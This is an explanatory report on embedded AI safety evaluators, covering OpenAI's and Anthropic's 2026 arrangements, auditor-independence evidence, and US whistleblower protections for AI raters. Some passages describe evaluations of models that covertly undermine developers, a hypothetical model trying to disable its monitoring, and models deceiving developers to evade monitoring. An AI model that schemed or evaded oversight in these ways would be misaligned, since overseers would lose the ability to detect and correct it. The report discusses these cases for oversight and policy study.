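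### What OpenAI agreed with the four evaluators

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 put evaluators inside the company for weeks or months, which should ease the problems of time and access. The evaluators' tasks and terms differ considerably. The table draws on the OpenAI and Apollo announcements, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, and on the newsletter's account of the Transluce terms.

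| Evaluator | What it examines | Duration | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, six people | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to and can ask for redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | One training run; a broader review of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
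| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

METR may examine only one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can query saved versions of the model, read records of the model's behaviour and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the survey METR had proposed in October.

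Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is a poor example of outside scrutiny, because OpenAI is the main audience for the results. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its models, which resembles consulting more than auditing. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi. Goodfire reportedly turned down the idea, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

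Apollo Research has published the fullest terms. It wants to check four claims: that training did not reward a model for undermining its developers' controls, that determined testing does not bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) explains that all four matter because a model that behaves well in tests may still have misbehaved during internal use, and a lack of recorded misbehaviour is weak evidence if nobody could have noticed it.

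To check the agreed claims, Apollo gets relevant code and data, along with training results that include the rewards and available reasoning, and it can question intermediate versions of models. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information might be unfavourable.

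### Who can redact what, and what employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo Research plans two public reports, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. The paper calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

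This improves on the terms of the monitoring review but doesn't settle every case. Suppose Apollo concludes that a training method taught a model to hide its mistakes, and the best evidence is a description of the method. OpenAI could sincerely object to publishing the description because it is a trade secret, but the finding would be less convincing without it. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and state that it had omitted the evidence. It is unclear who would decide if the two disagreed about whether something was confidential or only embarrassing.

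Under a separate rule, Apollo may not publish information based on its conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

There is a good case for such a rule, since engineers can be mistaken and people would soon stop talking to an outside team that published office gossip. But if an engineer said that a model tried to disable its monitoring in June, Apollo would need to find the incident in the logs. If those logs fell outside the agreed period, Apollo would depend on OpenAI to confirm the story, and readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified claim.

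NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. It isn't clear whether they must also give the employee's name. Either way, an Apollo researcher at the next desk isn't a confidential channel for a concern about falsified grades. Investigating such complaints isn't Apollo's task, and a vendor's rater would probably never meet its team.

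OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. This makes the system more flexible, but assessors still can't publish what an employee tells them without OpenAI's involvement.

### Altman's pledge of "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, two months before the agreements, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. The agreements fall short of that. thezvi points out that they are short pilots without access to the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

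Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Korbak and Balesni, were among the critics. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. Both have a grievance against OpenAI, but they know better than most people what access its employees have.

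OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The November agreements may well satisfy the accord, though Altman's pledge was more ambitious.

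The strongest reason for caution about giving evaluators access is that they move between competitors. METR studied the internal use of AI agents at four rival companies in early 2026, so its staff could unintentionally carry a secret from one to another. CNA reports that AI companies fear this. OpenAI can reduce the risk without refusing access. During the monitoring review, it escorted each visitor on site and issued devices that never left the building. Evaluators could still remember a clever idea, but so could employees who leave for a rival.

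In early December, the disagreement with Apollo became public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

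OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with its transcripts and monitors, that they could contact staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI didn't specify which part of Meinke's statement it considered wrong.

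One run can be enormous and still give Apollo only part of what it needs. From that run alone, Apollo might be able to judge what the training rewarded, but it would struggle to say whether any model had misbehaved during months of internal use. So Chen and Meinke could both be describing the same access accurately. The episode also shows that an evaluator can publicly criticise a developer while still working inside it, although Meinke was criticising the terms of access. Apollo hasn't yet published its findings.

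### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic announced its own embedded evaluators in mid-September and chose the consulting firm Accenture, which had earlier supplied writers for Google's Bard. According to NPR, Accenture's evaluators will have access similar to an employee's, so at least as described, Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to what both companies promised.

Under a separate business arrangement, Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other companies. An unfavorable safety report could hurt sales that another part of Accenture is trying to make. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

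Accenture does have the advantage of many other clients, so it would survive losing Anthropic. A small nonprofit that studies unreleased models could lose much of its purpose if the few companies that own them stopped inviting it. But Accenture's evaluators could still hesitate to publish even with complete access, and Apollo could lack the evidence for a result it was eager to publish. It is unclear who may redact Accenture's findings or how much of them the public will see, so the comparison with OpenAI's terms is incomplete.

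### The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has run an experiment on whether AI evaluators write more favorable reports about developers who pay them or give them access. The best evidence on client-paid testing comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

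For those plants, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and the researchers had independent staff measure pollution there too.

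Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, so the auditors evidently knew what result the plant needed.

Under the new system, in which auditors were randomly assigned, centrally paid and subject to checks, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that incentives, and not just a few dishonest people, caused much of the problem. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

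The experiment is strong evidence that auditors chosen and paid by the client can become badly unreliable, even when the law requires the audit. Under the White House Accord, each developer can also choose its own auditor. But the Gujarat figures can't be used to estimate how often AI evaluators mislead the public. Auditors in Gujarat invented or altered readings, and there is no comparable evidence against METR, Apollo or the others. These organisations also publish for specialists who are keen to find mistakes.

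The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. This matters for AI testing because central payment would do little for METR, which already takes no fee. METR needs access from developers, and a central fund could not provide it unless someone had the power to make developers grant it. Gujarat's regulator could require a plant to admit an auditor it had not chosen, but an AI company that disliked its assigned evaluator could withdraw from a voluntary scheme.

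Repeat checks could carry over more easily, at least for some tests. In the example case, an independent expert could regrade a random sample of the 1,000 responses, much as staff in Gujarat remeasured the same chimneys. Apollo's judgement that training did not reward subversion would be far harder to recheck, because two competent teams could examine the same records and disagree. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants and many auditors than with a handful of developers and a few dozen evaluation organisations, some of which specialise in only biology or only hacking.

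### Boeing's certification staff and the 2020 law

In aviation, people who review safety from inside a company have faced pressure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying aircraft to the manufacturers' own employees. At Boeing, these employees checked designs for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries and had deadlines to meet. Their position was closer to that of a developer's safety staff than to Apollo's, but like an embedded evaluator, they worked inside the company and needed its cooperation.

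In November 2016, while Boeing was seeking approval for the 737 MAX, it surveyed its employees who did certification work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the final report on the aircraft by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

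The survey shows that an official role is not enough to make people feel safe. These reviewers were acting for a federal regulator, with legal duties and usually a permanent job, yet more than a quarter of those who answered feared the consequences of reporting pressure. The survey measured what employees perceived, and it doesn't establish that pressure on any of them caused the crashes. Boeing deserves some credit for asking, since doing so risked producing an embarrassing result that Congress could find.

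Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large passenger aircraft to interfere with employees who do certification work. Interference includes harassment, berating and threats intended to influence their judgement improperly, as well as giving them other duties that conflict with that work. Supervisors who break the rule can face civil penalties, and the FAA must now approve the individual employees whom a manufacturer selects.

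The law prohibits the pressure itself, so the FAA doesn't need to prove that a reviewer gave in or that an aircraft was unsafe. The same rule would matter a great deal in AI evaluation, where a worker's only evidence may be a message in which someone demands a different result. No such law covers AI evaluators, though there are proposals for one.

The Act also required an expert panel to examine how manufacturers use this delegated authority. In 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the work, leaving less room for interference and retaliation. It also found that, despite the ban, managers could still retaliate against reviewers through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

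## Which US laws protect a contract worker who refuses or reports?

No US law protects every contract evaluator who refuses to falsify a safety grade or reports that someone else has. Protection depends on whether the worker is an employee, where they work, who is buying the model, and whether the conduct they object to is illegal. California passed an AI whistleblower law in 2025, but lawmakers removed contractors from it before the final vote. The most useful laws for an independent contractor are the federal False Claims Act, if the government is paying for the model, and New York's labour law, both of which are older and more general.

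The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes US protection as a patchwork of state and federal statutes, court-made rules and company policies. No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, but Congress has passed separate laws for some industries, including railways and food. Unless Congress passes the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a rater who reports a dangerous chatbot has to rely on a law written for another problem, such as fraud.

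### When a false safety claim is illegal

Many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and dishonestly changing a grade in an internal file is not necessarily illegal. It is more likely to be illegal if someone uses the result to mislead a customer, an investor or a government.

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has followed since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would matter to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. In 2025, it alleged that the company Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing showed 53% accuracy on general text. A developer could face a similar complaint if it falsified grades and used them to tell parents that its chatbot rarely mishandled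 talk of suicide. A vague promise to "take safety seriously" would be much harder to challenge.

A false statement is securities fraud only if it is important to investors, the company made it knowingly or recklessly, and it is connected with the purchase or sale of securities. The ban on securities fraud also applies to private companies that raise money from investors. In 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had told investors AI was completing purchases when workers were doing it by hand. An investor might well care that a developer's main model had failed a safety test on which its launch depended, but probably wouldn't care about a few wrong grades in a minor test.

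Some states now also regulate what AI developers say about safety. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and make no materially false statements about their compliance. Only these large developers face SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

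SB 53 excuses a developer's good-faith statement if it was reasonable in the circumstances. In the example case, an honest but one-sided review and a dishonest order both produced a published rate of 4.8% when the true rate was 6%. The FTC could in theory object to the published rate in either case, because it does not have to prove intent. A fraud claim over the honest review would probably fail, and SB 53 might excuse the rate that review produced, even if the grades concerned catastrophic risk.

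SB 53 may not cover some serious misconduct. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, written before the law passed, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagined a company whose tests show that its model can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether this was illegal. The company's conduct might still not breach SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk, which requires a threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The case against a large developer would be stronger if it had also broken its own framework or lied about following it.

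Many laws protect a worker who reasonably believes that the conduct is illegal, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. This helps raters, who usually can't see where a changed grade ends up. The worker still needs some basis for the belief. An instruction from a lead to change 14 grades supports a belief that someone falsified a result. If the lead wants them changed before the results go to a government customer, the rater also has a reason to think that the change was unlawful.

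### Federal laws against fraud and waste

The False Claims Act makes a company liable for knowingly submitting a false claim for federal money or using a false record to support one. It would apply if a developer used falsified test results to persuade an agency to pay for a model. "Knowingly" includes recklessness. The falsehood must matter to the government's decision to pay, so a wrong figure that the agency would have ignored isn't enough.

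Since 2009, the Act has protected contractors and agents as well as employees. It covers lawful steps towards a lawsuit and "other efforts to stop" violations, which can include complaining to a manager or refusing to take part. A worker who suffers retaliation can get their job back, along with twice their lost pay, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. The Act protects freelancers better than most employment laws do, but the company can argue that someone who simply stopped receiving tasks didn't lose anything the Act protects.

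A private person can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The share is normally 15% to 25% if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. That share can be much larger than the worker's lost wages. If falsified grades cost an agency $2 million, triple damages would be $6 million, and the worker's share in a case the government took over would be $900,000 to $1.5 million. A rater on the union survey's median hours and pay who was out of work for 20 weeks would lose $8,700 in wages, which comes to $17,400 when doubled.

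Another statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report a violation of law related to the contract, gross waste, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to involve a broken law, which would help a rater who thinks a model is unsafe but can't say what rule it breaks. The listed recipients include an agency's inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, Congress, law enforcement, and anyone at the contractor responsible for dealing with misconduct, but not journalists.

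The statute doesn't expressly protect refusal, and an independent contractor may not count as anyone's employee. Even a vendor's employee could have difficulty claiming protection if the vendor graded a general-purpose model that the developer later sold to many customers, including an agency, because the developer would argue that the vendor was never a subcontractor on the federal contract. That argument would be much weaker if the vendor had been hired specifically to test the agency's version. Military contracts fall under a similar law, and both laws have exceptions for intelligence agencies.

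### The securities laws after *Lawson* and *Digital Realty*

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report certain frauds or breaches of rules set by the SEC, the federal securities regulator. It bars retaliation by companies with publicly registered securities, such as Alphabet and Meta, and by their contractors and subcontractors. It applies to OpenAI or Anthropic only if the company has registered its securities at the time.

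In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that "an employee" in this law includes employees of a public company's private contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that ran Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public but had no employees of their own, so covering only a public company's staff would have protected none of the people who did the funds' work.

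By the same reasoning, an employee of one of Google's rating vendors could be protected for reporting a fraud on Alphabet's shareholders. But the Court did not settle how far the rule extends, and the vendor could argue that grading chatbot answers is too remote from anything shareholders rely on. To be protected, the worker must report to a supervisor, someone at the employer with authority to investigate, a federal agency or Congress. The worker has 180 days after the retaliation to complain to the Labor Department, and waiting three months for an account to be restored would use up about half of that time.

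The Dodd-Frank Act offers double back pay, but *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) limited who can claim it. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, told senior management about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him. The Supreme Court held unanimously that he wasn't a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank because he hadn't reported to the SEC before he was fired. A rater who follows the usual advice to tell the team lead first could lose this protection in the same way, although Sarbanes-Oxley might still apply.

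The SEC can also pay people, including freelancers, 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to more than $1 million in penalties. But a freelancer could still lose work for reporting, because Dodd-Frank bans retaliation only by an employer.

### When workers complain together

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The Appen raters used it after they complained about deadlines. Unlike the fraud laws, it can protect workers who take a labour dispute to a newspaper, unless they disparage the company too harshly or reveal information it may legitimately keep secret. It may also protect workers who refuse a task together.

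A complaint that "we will be locked out if we check these answers properly" is clearly about working conditions, but a complaint that the published failure rate is too low is less clearly so. It helps raters to mention any effect on their own work, such as discipline for refusing to change grades. A rater who acts alone and only on their own behalf is usually not protected.

The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, though the NLRB can decide that a worker is an employee even if the contract says "independent contractor". A worker normally has six months to file a charge and can win their job back with lost pay.

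### Federal rules that override secrecy agreements

Two federal rules allow some reports despite a non-disclosure agreement, and both cover freelancers. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone, including a private company, from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The SEC enforces the rule, so a worker ordinarily can't sue over a violation to recover lost pay.

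The other rule, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), is an exception to trade-secret law. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A rater could therefore describe a confidential grading guideline to a lawyer or the FTC for that purpose without liability under trade-secret law, but the exception would not cover sending it to a reporter.

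Congress expressly included contractors and consultants among the people whom companies should notify of this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. A company that leaves out the notice can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker in a federal trade-secret lawsuit. But the immunity covers only trade-secret claims, so it doesn't stop a vendor from ending a project. It also doesn't clearly permit a worker to copy thousands of transcripts in case some turn out to be relevant.

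| Federal law | Who is covered? | What must the report concern? | Who must receive it? | Is refusal protected? | What can the worker recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | Fraud involving federal money | No fixed list; internal complaints can count | Yes, if it is an effort to stop the fraud | Job, double back pay, other losses, legal costs |
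| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of federal contractors and subcontractors | Contract-related violations, gross waste or mismanagement, serious public danger | Responsible managers, inspectors general, contract officials, Congress and others | Not expressly | Job, back pay, damages, legal costs |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Certain frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Supervisor, investigator at the employer, federal agency or Congress | Not expressly | Job, back pay, other losses, legal costs |
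| Dodd-Frank | Employees who have reported to the SEC | Securities violations | The SEC | No | Job, double back pay, legal costs |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations | SEC staff | No | Nothing directly; the SEC can penalise the company |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Anyone | A suspected violation of law | A government official or lawyer, in confidence | No | Immunity from trade-secret claims |
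| National Labor Relations Act | Employees, except supervisors | Pay or working conditions, usually with colleagues | Colleagues, managers, agencies and sometimes the press | Sometimes, if workers refuse together | Job and lost pay |

### California's SB 53 and the missing contractors

The version of SB 53 introduced in early 2025 covered contractors as well as employees, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among changes made to address opponents' concerns.

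The final law protects a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court could read the definition so narrowly that it covers only part of one safety team.

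The definition doesn't specify whose employee the person must be. A vendor's employee who grades answers about nerve agents could argue that their job is to assess catastrophic risk, so the developer is barred from retaliating against them. That is a reasonable reading of the words, but it might not succeed. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, which suggests they didn't intend this reading, and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that organisations providing evaluations get no protection.

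A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves a single incident that would meet the casualty or damage threshold. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

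Most of the dangerous answers that raters describe fall outside this definition. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to kill themselves in 60 separate conversations, the deaths might not count as a single incident. The same is true of deaths from wrong doses of medicine. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen is working on a risk much closer to what lawmakers had in mind.

The law protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports, give monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

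SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can issue a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. An employee who wins may recover legal fees.

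All of this applies only if the developer is covered. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now, since companies have released more powerful models, but a rater can't easily work out how much computing power went into a model. Federal law can also preempt SB 53, so federal plans to displace state AI rules could weaken it.

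### California's general whistleblower law

California Labor Code section 1102.5 is more useful to many vendors' employees than SB 53, because it applies to every industry and does not require a catastrophe. It protects employees who report information if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. They can report to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

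The section, as reproduced on Tofigh Law's website, covers reports that are part of the employee's job. This matters for raters, whose job is to report unsafe answers, although the report must concern a violation of law and not just a bad answer. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), an employment-law handbook, adds that the section can cover reports about third parties. It could therefore protect a vendor's employee in California from retaliation by the vendor for reporting the developer.

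A report can also be protected even if the recipient already knows about the problem. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a bartender's complaint to a bar owner about unpaid wages was a protected disclosure even though the owner knew about them. By the same reasoning, if a lead orders a rater to change grades, the rater could be protected for telling that lead the change would be illegal.

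Section 1102.5 expressly protects refusal, but on stricter terms than reporting. The text published by FindLaw covers refusing to take part in an activity "that would result in a violation" of a statute or rule, and doesn't mention reasonable belief there. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that the employee must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. A rater who silently refuses therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one who refuses and explains in writing which law the change seems to break. The explanation can count as a report, which is protected even if the rater is reasonably mistaken.

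CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a workplace notice published by a California state university, lists reinstatement, lost wages and civil penalties as possible remedies. An employer also may not punish someone it only suspects of being a whistleblower. The civil penalty is up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. The Institute for Law & AI calls this meagre for a company with revenue over $500 million, but says a lawsuit for damages may be a better deterrent. The penalty would hurt a small staffing agency more, even if the developer had caused the problem.

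Section 1102.5 also bars an employer from adopting or enforcing a policy that stops employees from making these reports, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. SB 53 goes further for covered employees by barring a frontier developer from entering into a contract that prevents such reports.

### What the 2026 auditor laws add

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The one with whistleblower protections is AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). If employees of a registered AI auditor have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken AB 1405, the auditor may not prevent them from reporting this to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or a state misconduct website, or punish them for doing so.

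One of these rules requires independent, objective and impartial judgement in preparing findings. If a manager at a registered auditor told an employee to soften a finding to please a client, the employee could report the instruction even if the client had broken no law. This situation is unusually close to pressure on safety results. But the ban on retaliation covers only employees, so a freelancer could report through the website but would not be protected from retaliation.

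AB 1405 also has little immediate effect. The state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the registry, and registration will be compulsory only for audits of controls "necessary for compliance with state law". A voluntary pre-release test by an organisation such as METR might not require registration. AB 1405 gives workers no right to sue. The state can investigate the auditor, remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, but none of these steps would compensate the worker for lost wages.

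The other law, SB 813, has no section on reporting or retaliation. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will develop a way to designate expert "independent verification organizations" by 2028. Their pay must not depend on the result of an assessment, and the state must write procedures for suspending them that take into account misrepresentations in audit reports. A worker's evidence could be useful in a suspension case, but SB 813 doesn't protect the worker who supplies it. Developers don't have to hire these organizations, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the system as voluntary.

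### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It restricts false safety statements by large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An early draft included worker protections, but lawmakers removed them, so a whistleblower has to use the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law.

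Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has covered individual independent contractors who carry out work for an employer's business and are not employers themselves. A worker may report, or threaten to report, something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough, while the threshold in California's SB 53 is more than 50 people. A rater could therefore report a chatbot that encourages suicide without having to prove that the developer had lied about it.

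Section 740 also protects someone who objects to or refuses to take part in such an activity. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the worker reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. A worker who wins a claim can get their job back or receive future pay instead, along with lost wages, legal fees and, in serious cases, punitive damages. Freelancers have to show that losing access to tasks was retaliation and that New York law applies to their work.

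Illinois is also fairly protective. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, cite its general whistleblower law as covering a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger, even without a violation. The law also protects workers who refuse to take part in illegal conduct, and since 2025 its definition of "employee" has included many people whom companies call contractors. It is unclear whether Illinois's frontier AI measure, SB 315, would help people who work for a developer's vendors.

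| State law | Who is covered? | What must the report concern? | Who must receive it? | Is refusal protected? | What can the worker recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Covered employees"; contractors removed | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Attorney General, federal authority, a superior or certain colleagues | Only through section 1102.5 | Court orders and legal fees, plus remedies under other laws |
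| California section 1102.5 | Employees in all industries | A violation of law | Government, a superior or a colleague who can investigate | Yes, if the activity would break the law | Job, lost wages, damages, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California AB 1405 | Employees of registered AI auditors | The auditor's breach of AB 1405 | Attorney General, Labor Commissioner or state website | No | No remedy of its own |
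| California SB 813 | Nobody | – | – | No | Nothing |
| New York section 740 (the RAISE Act adds nothing) | Employees and many individual contractors | A violation of law or serious public danger | Supervisor or public body | Yes | Job or future pay, lost wages, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees, broadly defined | A violation of law or serious public danger | Government or a superior | Yes, for illegal conduct | Job, back pay, damages, legal fees |

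### The example case for a freelancer in California

Suppose the rater in the example case works from home in California under a freelance contract, refuses to change the 14 grades, and loses access two days later. The rater first has to establish that they are legally an employee. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business of the same kind.

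A vendor whose business is grading AI answers would struggle to show that this work is outside its usual business. So the rater may well be the vendor's employee under section 1102.5, even though the contract calls them a freelancer. The test has exemptions, and the rater may need a lawyer to argue that they are an employee.

The rater then needs a likely violation of law. If the grades concern suicide and the developer plans to advertise the result to parents, consumer deception is the best candidate. SB 53 would probably apply only if the grades concerned something like biological weapons. The rater's position is strongest if they told the lead in writing, before losing access, that the change would make the published figure false.

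The vendor might answer that it removed the rater for scoring 95% on gold questions when it required 97%. Section 1102.5 uses the same burden of proof as SB 53. If the rater shows that the report contributed to the removal, the vendor has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed the rater anyway. Its defence would be good if records showed that it had removed every other rater below 97%, but much weaker if it had kept twenty others with the same score.

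If the rater really is an independent contractor, section 1102.5, SB 53 and the National Labor Relations Act don't apply. The rater could still report to the SEC or disclose a trade secret confidentially to an official, but would have little protection against losing the work.

### The example case for a vendor's employee in Texas

A rater in Texas who is the vendor's employee has clearer employment status but weaker protection under state law. The Texas Whistleblower Act covers only government employees. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's law covers only employees whose contracts are governed by California law, so it probably won't help the rater even if the developer has its headquarters in California.

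Texas courts recognise one narrow exception to an employer's freedom to dismiss people. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand claimed that his employer had fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges illegally into the water. The Texas Supreme Court held that workers can sue if they were fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. Falsifying grades could be criminal fraud if it is done to cheat investors or customers out of money, but might not be if it is done to satisfy an impatient manager.

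The "sole reason" rule is a serious obstacle because the 95% gold score, which a California vendor would have to explain, could defeat the Texas claim if it played any part in the decision. The exception protects refusing but not reporting, so a rater who changed the grades and then told the authorities couldn't use it.

Federal law may offer more protection. If the developer is a public company, the rater can argue under *Lawson* that Sarbanes-Oxley protects them, provided they reported a reasonable belief that the false result would deceive shareholders. They would need to mention fraud, since saying only that the grades are wrong might not be enough. If several raters complained together about discipline for refusing to change grades, the National Labor Relations Act could also protect them. A rater who works alone on a private developer's model and reports a danger that breaks no law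 has almost no protection.

### The example case when a federal agency buys the model

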